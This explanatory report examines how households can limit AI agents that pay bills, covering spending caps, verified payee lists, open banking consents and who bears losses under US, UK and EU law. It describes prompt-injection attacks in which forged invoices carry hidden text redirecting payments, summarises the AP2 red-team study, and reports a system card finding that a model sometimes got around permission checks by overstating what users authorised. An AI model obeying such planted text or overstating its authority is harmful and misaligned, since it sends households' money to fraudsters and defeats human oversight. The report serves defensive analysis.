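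In the APEX tests, most of the apparent saving from spending caps came from refusing ordinary payments. Uddin and colleagues set limits of $10 per request and $100 a day. Recorded spending across six scenarios fell from $550 without the caps to $400 with them. But $100 of that $150 reduction came from the scenario meant to represent normal use, in which the system refused 20 of 40 requests because the daily budget had run out. The other $50 came from the overspending scenario.

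Uddin and colleagues describe the refusals as intentional, and the caps worked as their rules required. But a household saves nothing when its electricity payment is refused, because it still owes the money. A useful test of caps on bills would count the wrong payments stopped separately from the correct payments refused.

The household can accept a higher per-payment cap once it has set the other limits. If the agent can pay the electricity supplier only once a month, raising the cap from £200 to £250 adds at most £50 to what the supplier could receive each month.

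### Seasonal caps and waiting periods

Energy bills rise in winter, so the cap can rise with them. The household might allow up to £160 a month for electricity from April to September and £250 from October to March. The caps would total £2,460 over the year, compared with £3,000 if the cap were £250 every month.

Under the UK's open banking standard, the household would need two consents for this, one for each half of the year, because nobody can change the limits in an existing consent. Open Banking Limited allows a consent to start on a future date, so the household could approve both at once, as long as their dates don't overlap.

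An annual cap can do a similar job. The household expects to pay about £1,560 a year for electricity, so it could set a monthly cap of £250 and an annual cap of £1,700. That leaves room for a cold month but not for twelve inflated bills. An annual cap works less well if the errors come early. An agent that overpaid by £100 in each of the first three months would spend £300 too much, which is more than the spare £140, and the bank might then refuse a correct bill in December.

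Neither approach helps with an unusually high bill in June. The household could instead let the agent pay bills between £200 and £300 after a three-day wait. Software outside the agent would send an alert, hold the payment and release it on the fourth day unless the household objected.

The payment goes ahead if nobody responds to the alert, unlike under a rule that asks the household to approve exceptions. A family on holiday would still pay its £215 electricity bill on time. But it would also pay an incorrect £280 bill if nobody read the alert, so this rule suits known billers and moderate amounts.

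Banks themselves may not be able to delay the payment. Open Banking Limited says that variable recurring payments are single, immediate payments and that the standard doesn't support future dates. The payment provider or other software would have to hold the request before sending it to the bank.

Since 2024, UK law has allowed banks to delay some payments, but only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer (explanatory note published by Better Regulation, 2024). The bank can then hold the payment for a limited time while it decides whether to proceed. A high bill in a cold month would not normally justify a delay.

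A household could apply a shorter wait to every regular bill, since these usually arrive well before they are due. If each payment waited a day and an agent made 60 requests in an hour, the household could cancel them all before any money left the account. Each wait would have to start early enough for the bill to be paid on time, and the household would need to exempt anyone who expects to be paid on the spot, such as a plumber.

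## Whether a list of approved payees stops misdirected payments

A spending cap does not control who receives the money. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary published on 2 December 2026 by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, gives a hypothetical example. A very small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money there. The owner has not clicked a malicious link or approved the payment.

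If the forged invoice is for £600, the £1,000 cap does not stop the payment. The fraudster chooses the amount and will probably pick one the business is used to paying. A monthly cap would limit the damage from a series of forged invoices, but the first £600 would still go to the fraudster.

A frequency limit could also make the software refuse the real invoice if it counts payments by supplier name, because the forged invoice would already have used up the supplier's one payment for the month. If the software counts by account number, the limit does not stop the first payment to the fraudster, whose account has no earlier payments.

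A payee list would stop this payment if the list contained account details that the owner had verified in advance. Software outside the agent would compare the sort code and account number in each request with the saved ones, and refuse the payment if they differed. The hidden text might still mislead the agent, but it could not affect the comparison. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from wider discretion to choose recipients, and a list of this kind gives the agent only the former.

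### Where the account number comes from

Direct debit has less of this problem because the payer never supplies the destination account. Only billers that a bank has vetted can collect, and the money goes to the biller's own registered account. If an electricity supplier moves to a new bank, it arranges the change itself, and the household normally does nothing.

With a bank transfer, the payer supplies the account number. An agent that makes transfers can send money to any account that accepts them, including one a fraudster has just opened. The household must therefore keep a reliable, up-to-date record of each supplier's account.

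A fraudster can also try to move the household off direct debit, for example with a forged letter claiming that the latest collection failed and asking for £130 by transfer. The agent can pay that £130 only if it can make transfers as well as check direct debits. Keeping the six bills on direct debit therefore protects the household more if the agent cannot pay them any other way.

Some agents could look up account numbers with a software tool instead of reading them from bills. The household would then depend on whoever runs the tool. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of version 0.2 of the payment protocol AP2, includes tool operators among the possible attackers. If the agent and the merchant use the same tool server, someone who compromises it may be able to interfere with both. A saved account number helps here too, because the software can check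 the agent's request against it, wherever the agent found the number.

### Gaps in a payee list

What a list records about each payee determines how many wrong payments it can catch. The table shows five wrong payments, all within the household's spending limits, and whether each would pass the check against the list.

| Payment | List of names | Names and account numbers | Names, account numbers and customer numbers |
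|---|---|---|---|
| £130 to a fraudster's account under the electricity supplier's name | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| £130 to a fraudster's account that the household has saved as the supplier's | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| £45 to a fraudster who uses the same payment processor's account as the broadband company | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| £130 to the real supplier under another person's customer number | Passes | Passes | Fails |
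| £180 to the real supplier when the household owes £130 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A list of names alone gives little protection because anyone can put the supplier's name on a bill. The agent would request a payment with the right name but the wrong account number, and the list would give the software no account number to check against.

Saving the account number creates a new target for fraud. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so a letter announcing new details is not suspicious in itself. If the household updates its list because of a forged letter, later payments go to the fraudster and pass every check. The household might discover this only when the real supplier asks about missing payments. After two monthly bills, it would have lost £260.

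One payee can also represent many sellers. Aviv and colleagues describe a marketplace that deals with the shopping agent under a single identity and chooses the sellers behind it. The user may approve a mandate for the marketplace without seeing which seller supplies the goods. Bills can have a similar problem if the broadband company collects payments through a payment processor that uses one account for thousands of businesses. Approving that account in effect approves all of them, and the customer number or payment reference then determines which business gets the £45. A processor can avoid this by giving each business its own account number.

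The payment reference matters even when the bank account belongs to the supplier alone. Suppose a forged bill contains the electricity supplier's real bank details but the fraudster's customer number. The household's £130 would pay for the fraudster's electricity. The supplier could trace the money and credit it to the right customer, so this mistake is easier to correct than a transfer to a fraudster's bank account.

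The risk is greater when the payee is a credit card company. A payment with the wrong card number could clear a fraudster's debt and free up credit for them to spend at once. Saving the household's customer or card number in the list of approved payees would block such a payment, as long as someone updates the list whenever the number changes.

A list of approved payees cannot detect an inflated bill from a real biller. Aviv and colleagues note that a malicious merchant may overcharge or substitute items. With household bills, mistaken meter readings are probably a more common cause of inflated charges than dishonesty. To catch inflated bills, the household needs a cap and a comparison with earlier bills.

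### Who may change the list

If the agent can edit the list, the fraudster only needs to add an instruction to the hidden text to save the new account to the list before paying it. The software would then find the account on the list and let the payment through.

The agent also should not be able to add a payee by reporting that the household agreed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the company's tests of that model, describes rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together with very rare cases of it starting other agents with permission checks disabled, these made up fewer than 0.01% of the responses Anthropic monitored. The model was trying to complete the user's task, so an agent could overstate what the household authorised even when no fraudster is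 involved. It might similarly accept new bank details to prevent a late payment.

In AP2, the agent drafts the mandate, including the list of allowed merchants, and the household approves it on a screen that does not use a language model. Aviv and colleagues point out that an attacker who influences the agent before this stage could get it to draft a looser list. The household's signature on that list would still be valid. The screen helps only if it displays every payee accurately and the household reads them all, and one extra payee is much harder to spot among 200 than among six.

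The household could choose its payees from past bank payments instead of relying on the agent's draft. The account holder would make later changes in the bank's app, with a fingerprint check that the agent cannot complete. The agent could report that a bill contains new payment details, but the old ones would remain in place until the household had checked the change with the supplier.

The agent could also have to wait a day before paying a newly added payee, much like the four-hour delay that new EU rules will put on increases to spending limits. During that day, the bank could alert every account holder. Removing a payee should take effect immediately, because a delay would leave time for further payments. The household would still need an alert, since a fraudster might leave it without car insurance by removing the insurer from the list.

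A business with several staff can have one person enter a supplier's details and another confirm them. The owner in RUSI's example may have no colleague to confirm them, so the delay and a call to the supplier matter more.

For transfers, a variable recurring payment consent already provides much of this control, because the household approves the payee directly with its bank. If the supplier's account changes, the household can give a new consent instead of letting the agent alter the old one.

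### What name-checking by banks adds

Banks can compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, as UK banks do through Confirmation of Payee. *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*, a summary of the EU reforms by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says that payment firms will have to check whether the name matches the account identifier and warn about any discrepancy. This will apply to transfers that the instant payment rules do not already cover.

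Like most of the new EU rules, this one will probably not apply until late 2028.

A person who enters the electricity supplier's name with a stranger's account number would see a warning that the two don't match and could stop the payment. If an agent is paying, the warning may reach only the agent. A forged bill could include a plausible explanation for the mismatch, and the agent might accept it. The payment system should therefore hold the payment until a person has seen the warning.

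The agent could also prevent a warning by entering the wrong name. If the forged bill claims that another company now collects payments for the supplier, the agent might enter that company's name. The name would match the fraudster's account, so the bank would give no warning. The agent can avoid this by using the name saved on the payee list instead of the one on the bill.

Name-checking also produces false alarms, for example when a plumber trades as a company but uses a bank account in their own name. It can miss fraud too, because a fraudster may open an account under a business name that resembles the supplier's. Even an exact match shows only who holds the account, not whether the household owes that person money.

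The name check is most useful when the household adds a payee, because the household has no earlier payment to compare with the new details. Once the household has confirmed the account, matching the full account number on each payment is more precise than matching the name.

### The AP2 red-team study

Even when the payee is genuine, someone can manipulate what the agent chooses to buy. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested this in *Whispers of Wealth*, a red-team study, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They built a shopping system on the first version of AP2 with four agents, one each for the shopper, the merchant, the payment processor and the provider of the shopper's payment details. All four used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model.

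The researchers ran ten trials in each of three conditions, using synthetic data in an isolated environment. In every trial, they gave the shopping agent the same request, for a pair of outdoor basketball shoes.

| Condition | What the attacker could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Nothing | No irrelevant product came first in any trial |
| Manipulated product description | Write the description of a product but not touch signatures or payment details | The attacker's product came first in 10 of 10 trials |
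| Malicious user | Send the system any request but not access its databases directly | The system exposed another user's data in 2 of 10 trials |

In six of the ten trials with a manipulated description, the top product clearly conflicted with the shopper's requirements, such as the preferred brand. In the other four, the top product partly fitted the request, so it was less clear to Debi and colleagues that the attack had put it first. In the test with a malicious user, the system made partial attempts to reach another person's data in three further trials.

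The samples are small. At the 95% confidence level, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%, and two in ten with anything from about 3% to 56%. The researchers wrote the attacks by hand and tested one model on one shopping task. They measured which product came first, not how many people bought it. In the version they tested, the shopper still had to approve the purchase and might have noticed the wrong brand.

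The study's main point doesn't depend on the exact rates. AP2's signatures prevent anyone from changing a purchase after the shopper approves it, but the agent has already chosen the product by then. A valid signature shows what the shopper approved, not whether the agent had good reasons for suggesting it. If the agent is manipulated into choosing the wrong shoes and the shopper approves them, the system still processes the payment correctly.

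A payee list would not have helped the shopper if the manipulated product came from a permitted seller. Household bills leave less room for this kind of manipulation because the agent does not choose an electricity supplier every month. But it can still pay a forged bill, and the mandate for that payment could carry the agent's valid signature. Debi and colleagues recommend filtering the material that agents read and having software outside the language model check sensitive actions. Matching account numbers is one such software check.

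Version 0.2 of AP2 has not solved the problem. Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to that version and rate eight as high in at least one type of system. No complete public AP2 deployment was available, so they built their own test system and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

One of these threats, manipulation of the information an agent reads before anyone signs, scores 7.2 out of 10. The researchers averaged a conventional security score of 8.3 with a 6.5 for agent features such as autonomy and tool use, then multiplied the result by 0.97 because the evidence came from demonstrations rather than real attacks. The score is for a system with no protections, so an operator with good controls would face a lower risk.

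### How often newer models follow hidden instructions

Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025, and developers have since reported much lower success rates for prompt injection. The table below shows results from the developers' own system cards, as reported by VentureBeat, The Decoder and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The tests differ, so the table does not rank the models.

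| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Browser agent without added safeguards | 31.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | The same agent with safeguards | 0.5% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser agent in 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Instructions hidden in content the agent processes | 3.77% on average |
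| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Attacks sent directly through chat | About 0.05% |

The GPT-5.6 results depend on the type of attack. A forged bill is content that the agent processes, so the 3.77% figure is more relevant to bills than the 0.05% one. The Opus 4.8 results show that the safeguards around a model also make a large difference, and a household cannot assume that every agent built on the same model has those safeguards.

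In Anthropic's September results, Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model to date on an external prompt injection test, but it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A fraudster could exploit that weakness by writing on a bill that the account holder had already approved the new bank details.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its prompt injection tests. Anthropic also found Opus 5.5 more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The company has since released newer models, including the two it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

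Even a low rate can be profitable because forged bills cost little to send. If a fraudster sent one to 10,000 households and 3.77% of their agents each paid £130, the fraudster would collect about £49,000. This is only an illustration, since OpenAI did not measure forged household bills, and email filters and banks would stop some attempts. But if each household had a list of verified account numbers that its agent could not change, the software would block all 377 payments.

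No laboratory result removes the need for that check. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%. Fraudsters also look for cases developers did not test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Known bills, new suppliers and shopping

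A closed list suits the six household bills because the household knows the payees in advance and may pay the same accounts for years. If it changes broadband supplier once in a year, it has to replace only one entry, and the agent can keep paying the other payees without anyone deciding again where the money should go.

A small business would have more work. Suppose the business in RUSI's example pays 40 invoices and takes on two new suppliers each month. The owner would verify 24 new accounts a year instead of approving 480 payments. The list saves less effort if the business rarely uses the same supplier twice, because most invoices need a new entry.

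A closed list of payees does not suit shopping well, because people often use an agent to find sellers they do not already know. RUSI describes what happened after the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. The clothing company Next bought the brand, and the retailer's own website closed. Fraudsters built copycat sites to trap people looking for the old one. In June, Ask Silver, a service that checks possible scams, found some of these sites in ChatGPT's answers to people looking for products.

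A list of familiar shops would have blocked purchases from the copycats, but also from legitimate shops the customer had never used. If the agent asks the customer to approve a new seller, the copied branding may deceive the customer too. The customer would need evidence from outside the site, such as confirmation from Next that it runs the site. A one-time card for the exact price would at least limit the amount at risk.

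Agents are already doing some of this searching. RUSI cites the department store John Lewis, which said searches from AI agents had risen from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year. These figures don't show how many agents completed a purchase.

A household can separate the search for a new electricity supplier from the regular payments that follow. The agent could compare tariffs and recommend a company without having permission to pay it. The household would then check the company and set up the direct debit itself, so the agent would never need to handle the supplier's account number.

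## Who bears the loss when an agent pays wrongly

When a direct debit goes wrong, the bank refunds the household and recovers the money from the biller, which promised on joining the scheme to repay errors. Usually nobody has made that promise for an agent's payment, so who bears the loss depends on the country, the payment method and whether the law counts the payment as authorised.

Suppose one of these things happens to the example household:

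- A thief breaks into the agent provider's systems, copies the household's payment credential and uses it to take £500.
- A fraudster emails a forged electricity bill, and the agent pays the fraudster £130.
- The agent pays the electricity supplier £1,300 instead of £130.
- The household asks the agent to file a plumber's quotation for £180, but the agent mistakes it for a bill and pays it.

### Handing over a credential under Regulation E

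Under Regulation E, a transfer from a US consumer's account is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. A consumer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50. Reporting later can raise that limit to $500, or more once the 60-day reporting deadline has passed.

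The definition has an exception that is very important for agents. A transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the "access device" to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. An access device is a card, code or other means of starting transfers. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) specifies that this includes a username and password.

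The official commentary on the regulation gives the example of a family member or co-worker who makes transfers beyond what the consumer allowed. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers until notifying the bank. The bank sees only a valid login, so the consumer who chose the helper bears the loss.

Suppose an American household gives an agent its bank login to pay six bills, and the agent sends $180 to the plumber by mistake. The bank can refuse a refund because the household supplied the login. If the household phones the bank at noon to withdraw the agent's authority and the agent sends another $180 at three o'clock, the later payment is unauthorised. It would not be unauthorised if the household had told only the agent provider.

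The commentary does not mention software, so how it applies to AI agents is open to dispute. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could argue that the agent provider is the person who received the login, or that the agent is a tool the consumer used to make the transfer. Under either argument, the household bears the $180 loss.

The forged bill is a harder case because the household gave its login to the agent but never to the fraudster. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person making it got the access device through fraud or robbery. The household could argue that the fraudster in effect used the login. The bank could answer that the fraudster never had it, and that the agent resembles a co-worker who believed a forged invoice. The bank's comparison seems closer to the wording, which was not written for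 this case.

Lande (2026), a lawyer who writes for banks, warns them in *New Reg E Liability* that they could end up covering agents' mistakes. Lande asks whether a debit card counts as stolen if an agent uses it to buy 260 chicken nuggets. A customer might also claim they were fraudulently induced to give the agent their card details, on the understanding that it would never place such an order. But that claim requires deception, so a malfunction alone would not support it.

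Lande also points out that the customer must show they received no benefit. This is a problem for the household whose agent overpaid the electricity supplier, because the extra $1,170 probably appears as credit on its electricity account.

Regulation E separately requires banks to investigate "incorrect" transfers. If the supplier collects $1,300 by direct debit when the household owes $130, the household can report an error. But if the agent tells the bank to send $1,300 and the bank does so, the bank has a good argument that it made no error.

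### Credit card disputes under Regulation Z

Credit cards fall under Regulation Z, which limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use is authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority is what an outsider would reasonably infer from the customer's conduct. Goodwin thinks this standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

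Credit card customers can also dispute a charge for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, even if the charge was authorised. The customer writes to the card issuer within 60 days of the statement and can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. The issuer has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute.

If the agent pays the plumber's $180 quote by credit card and the plumber never does the work, the household can use this right without discussing what it told the agent. It can do the same if the agent pays a fraudster who supplies nothing. The right does not help with the $1,300 electricity payment if the supplier credits all of it to the household's account.

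In practice, the merchant bears the loss in these disputes, according to Goodwin. Goodwin also expects some customers to misuse them. A customer who merely dislikes the agent's choice has an incentive to describe the purchase as a failed delivery. Merchants with many disputed charges risk being penalized or losing their card processing. Direct debit puts similar pressure on billers.

An agent can use a debit card in much the same way as a credit card, but debit card disputes fall under Regulation E. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports the same difference from a banking conference in November. An American household can therefore improve its legal position by giving the agent a credit card instead of a debit card, at least for one-off purchases.

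Businesses have less protection. Goodwin explains that state law lets a bank and a business customer agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the business generally bears the loss from a payment nobody authorised.

### Consent in the UK and the EU

Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can consent in advance, as RUSI notes, and must do so in a form agreed with the bank. The Regulations lack the American exception for furnished credentials. A UK bank therefore has to argue that the customer consented to the payment, and a record that someone used the customer's login does not always prove this.

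It can be difficult to establish what the consent covers. RUSI argues that permission to settle an invoice does not necessarily extend to a payment the agent made because of malicious instructions inside it. If a household told its agent to "keep the bills paid", the scope of its consent is open to dispute. If its consent names six accounts, the household can show that it never agreed to pay a seventh. But that list can also count against the household if the agent pays a listed supplier £180 instead of £130, because the payment falls within the consent.

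The stolen £500 is an unauthorised payment on any reading, and the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, though it can deduct up to £35. But customers must take reasonable steps to keep their security details safe. If they break that duty deliberately or through gross negligence, they can lose the whole amount. A bank could argue that typing a password into an unlicensed agent is a deliberate breach. Even so, if the bank should have required strong authentication, such as a password plus a phone approval, and let the thief in without it, the bank bears the loss unless the customer acted fraudulently.

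The UK rules originally implemented EU law, so current EU rules are similar, with €50 in place of £35. The EU's new Payment Services Regulation will add some ways to recover money. According to Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026), a bank that fails to check the payee's name must refund a payment misdirected as a result. Payment schemes and technical service providers can also be directly liable for certain failures. But the liability for technical providers applies to those that serve payees or payment firms. A household's agent serves the payer, so many agent providers may fall outside it.

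### Scam refunds when the victim is software

Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Consumers, charities and very small businesses qualify. At its launch the scheme covered up to £85,000 per claim and split the cost equally between the sending and receiving banks.

The rules define such a scam as dishonest conduct meant to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into transferring money, but a forged bill may deceive an agent without the household ever seeing it. RUSI concludes that the payment may fall outside both the ordinary refund rules, because it looks authorised, and the scam rules, because a person was not involved enough in making it.

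The household could reply that if the agent's decision counts as the household's consent, a trick played on the agent should count as a trick played on the household. If the decision doesn't count as consent, the payment was unauthorised and the ordinary refund rules apply. This argument seems fair, but a court or ombudsman would still have to read "consumer" broadly enough to include a consumer's software.

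A bank can refuse to refund a scam payment if the customer was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a clear warning about that payment. If the warning appeared only in the agent's browser session, the household had no chance to heed it. The bank may still argue that the household delegated the reading of warnings when it let the agent make the payment.

Even a successful claim may recover little of a household bill, because banks can deduct an excess of up to £100. A customer claiming for a £130 payment could get back only £30.

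The EU's coming refund for bank impersonation has the same problem with agents, since it too requires a manipulated consumer.

### Likely outcomes for the four failures

In the table, "settled" means the legal text answers the question fairly directly. "Argued" means the outcome depends on how older wording applies to software or on disputed facts. The US card column covers only credit cards, because debit cards follow the rules for transfers.

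| Failure | Where | Direct debit | Card | Bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief takes £500 | UK and EU | Bank refunds (settled) | Bank refunds (settled), unless the customer was grossly careless (argued) | Same as card |
| Thief takes $500 | US | Bank refunds if the customer reports in time (settled) | Customer loses at most $50 (settled) | Customer loses at most $50 after a prompt report (settled), though some banks' new terms differ |
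| Fraudster deceives agent | UK and EU | Forged bill cannot redirect the collection | Depends on what the customer consented to (argued) | Depends on consent and, in the UK, on the scam rules (argued) |
| Fraudster deceives agent | US | Forged bill cannot redirect the collection | Customer can dispute services never delivered (settled) | Customer probably bears the loss (argued) |
| Right biller, too much | UK and EU | Bank refunds (settled) | Bank refunds if the customer left the amount open and the charge was unreasonably high (settled); otherwise the biller owes the excess | Biller owes the excess; bank refund unlikely |
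| Right biller, too much | US | Bank corrects the error (settled) | Biller owes the excess; issuer may help if the biller overcharged (argued) | Biller owes the excess; bank refund unlikely |
| Agent misreads instructions | UK and EU | Rarely arises, because the biller starts the payment | Depends on consent (argued) | Depends on consent (argued) |
| Agent misreads instructions | US | Rarely arises, because the biller starts the payment | Customer can dispute undelivered work (settled) but probably not an unwanted purchase (argued) | Customer bears the loss until notifying the bank (settled for human helpers, argued for software) |

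The overpayment is the least worrying of these, because the household knows where its £1,170 went and the electricity supplier has no right to keep it. The money sent to the fraudster is the hardest to recover, and the law on it is the least certain.

Even with direct debit, an agent could misread an offer and sign the household up for boiler insurance. Someone paying in euros could simply reclaim the payment within eight weeks, but a UK payer might have to persuade the bank that this was a payment error and not a contract dispute.

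### The terms that US banks changed in November 2026

In October, large US banks restricted outside agents' access to accounts. In November, several of them turned to the losses those agents might cause.

Citi (2026) added a Section H on outside AI agents to its online agreement. A notice at the top cautions customers against using such agents and refers to customers' responsibility for what the agents do on their behalf. A Korean news article (송, 2026), drawing on TechCrunch and other outlets, reports that once a customer gives an agent their login, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised by the customer. This applies even when the agent misunderstands instructions or exceeds the permission the customer gave, and Citi accepts no duty to check the agent's actions against those instructions.

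If the login leaks or the agent passes it on, Citi's terms also class the actions of whoever receives it as authorised, except where applicable law provides otherwise. A Citi spokesperson said the bank wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their credentials.

Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (Wells Fargo, 2026) states that the bank "may" treat requests from an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer. The agreement itself is worded more strongly. As quoted in *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), it deems an agent's transactions "initiated and authorized directly by you" and makes customers responsible even when someone has manipulated the agent's inputs, which covers the forged electricity bill.

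Customers must also withdraw an agent's authority in good time, keep evidence that they did so and show it to the bank on request. The bank can require customers to register their agents. Faisal notes that the definition of an agent is broad enough to include a scheduled bookkeeping script, and that law and regulation can override the liability terms.

The version of Wells Fargo's agreement in force from May already treated transactions by a customer's representatives as authorised, including ones the customer "did not want or intend", unless the law prohibited this. But it defined a representative as a person. The November change makes clear that the bank wants to treat transactions by software the same way.

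PNC and Citizens both disclaim responsibility for AI agents that customers let into their accounts. PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and the same week Citizens sent an email to warn customers that they were responsible for everything an AI assistant did, according to 송.

### Whether bank terms can override consumer law

An agreement cannot waive the rights that consumers have under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E. A bank's terms can reduce a customer's liability below the limits in Regulation E but cannot raise it above them. Under the official commentary, a customer's carelessness does not raise it either, even if they wrote their PIN on their card.

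Citi's clause on leaked logins therefore looks hard to enforce against a consumer. Suppose a thief steals a login from the agent provider and transfers $500, and the customer reports this the next day. Regulation E limits the customer's loss to $50, but Citi's clause would make the customer bear all $500. The exception for furnished credentials doesn't cover the thief, because it applies only to someone who received the login from the customer. The regulation should prevail, and Citi's own exception for applicable law supports this.

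The new terms matter less when an agent misreads its instructions, because they largely repeat the existing rule that the customer who shared the login bears the loss until they notify the bank. Wells Fargo's demand for evidence could still make a difference, because Regulation E requires only that the customer notify the bank, and someone who did so by phone may have no proof.

A harder case falls between these, where the contract states that the customer gave the agent full authority. The bank might argue that this only records the authority given and waives no one's rights, while the customer might argue that it is in effect a waiver. 송 relays the business site Startup Fortune's observation that defining authority this way takes a payment out of the unauthorised category before any dispute begins.

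UK banks could not simply copy Citi's clause. The Payment Services Regulations forbid terms that give consumers less protection than the Regulations require, and courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms in consumer contracts. But the bank and customer can agree how the customer gives consent, so a UK bank would have more scope to influence who bears the loss through those terms.

송 reports that no US government agency had taken a public position on the new terms by 21 November, and courts and regulators did not appear to have tested the banks' interpretation. In the UK, the FCA has told firms to consider what liabilities could follow from agents' payments but has not said who should bear them.

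A clause can affect customers even if a court would not enforce it. A customer who loses $500 to a thief may never ask for a refund if they read in the terms that they authorised the transfer.

### How settled the law is

Goodwin describes the division of losses between customers and banks as largely settled. It says a customer who gives credentials to a human or an AI agent is responsible for what follows, unless the bank had notice that the customer had withdrawn the authority or the bank broke its own security procedures. How losses should be divided between the customer and the agent provider remains an open question.

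The apparent conflict with RUSI's grey area arises partly because Goodwin writes about US law, which has an express rule on furnished credentials, while RUSI writes about UK law, where the test is what the payer consented to. But Lande treats authorisation as an open question under the same US regulation that Goodwin discusses. He considers whether the customer benefited, but not the exception for furnished credentials, which is the banks' best argument.

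Goodwin's view is persuasive when an agent misreads its instructions, but less so when a thief or fraudster is involved. According to Albu, Bank of America restricted agents partly because liability was unsettled, which suggests that banks have some doubt too.

Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. But court rulings may come slowly. The May version of Wells Fargo's agreement sends most disputes to binding arbitration and waives class actions. Few customers would pursue a $130 loss on their own, and arbitration produces few public precedents.

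Even less law covers the dispute with the agent provider. Goodwin expects decisions case by case, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Its example is an agent that books a connecting flight with a one-hour stop, during which the passenger must clear customs and check their bags in again. The ticket follows every instruction the user gave but is useless. A provider can also write terms that leave such losses with the customer, as Stripe does for its Link wallet.

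### Who could take the biller's place

According to PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney argued at the November conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Providers have the most control over these errors, but they may not be best able to pay for the losses.

| Party | What it could prevent | Whether it could repay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Misread instructions, many manipulated payments and theft from its own systems | Depends on its finances; one software fault could bring thousands of claims |
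| Customer's bank | Payments outside limits that it holds, and some suspicious transfers | Usually, but it will want to recover the money |
| Merchant or biller | Overpayments, by comparing them with its own bills | A real biller holds the excess; a fraudster has probably moved it |
| Insurer | Nothing directly, though it can refuse to cover providers with poor controls | Up to the limit of the policy |

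The overpaid biller should return the excess, since it has the money and can see what the household owed. The agent provider is the better candidate to bear losses from misread instructions and forged bills. If the provider had to pay for these errors, it would have a reason to check account numbers and question unusual bills.

UK law already has something close to the biller's promise. When a licensed open banking company starts a payment that the customer did not authorise, the customer's bank refunds the customer first, so the household does not have to wait while the two companies argue about fault. If the open banking company was responsible, it must compensate the bank immediately on request. Licensed open banking companies must also hold professional indemnity insurance or a similar guarantee.

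Extending this arrangement to agent providers would require two changes. It would have to include providers that hold no licence, as many don't because customers give them a login or card. It would also have to cover mistakes an agent makes within its authority, because the rule covers only unauthorised payments.

The cost might be modest in ordinary years. If the household made 72 payments a year, averaging £100 each, and one in 500 went wrong, the expected loss would be £14.40 a year before any recoveries. At one in 100, it would be £72. Nobody has measured the error rate for agents paying household bills, so these figures show only how the cost changes with the rate.

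A fault in a widely used agent is a greater danger for whoever promises to repay, because it could affect every customer on the same day. Enforced limits make this risk far easier for an insurer to price because they cap the total loss. If 100,000 households each have a limit of £600 a month, the provider and its insurer know that these payments cannot cost them more than £60 million in a month. If the agent had bank logins instead, and the accounts held an average of £3,000 each, the same fault could cost £300 million.

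In the EU, banks will also be able to recover some losses from hosting companies that store illegal content leading to a fraudulent payment, according to Freshfields. This might help with payments to a copycat shop, but a forged bill sent by email may not involve a website.

### False claims and the evidence to test them

Easy refunds would tempt some customers to lie. Someone could tell an agent to send £180 to a friend, then claim that the agent had misread the instruction. If the bank refunded every such claim immediately, the friend would keep the £180 and the agent provider would cover the refund.

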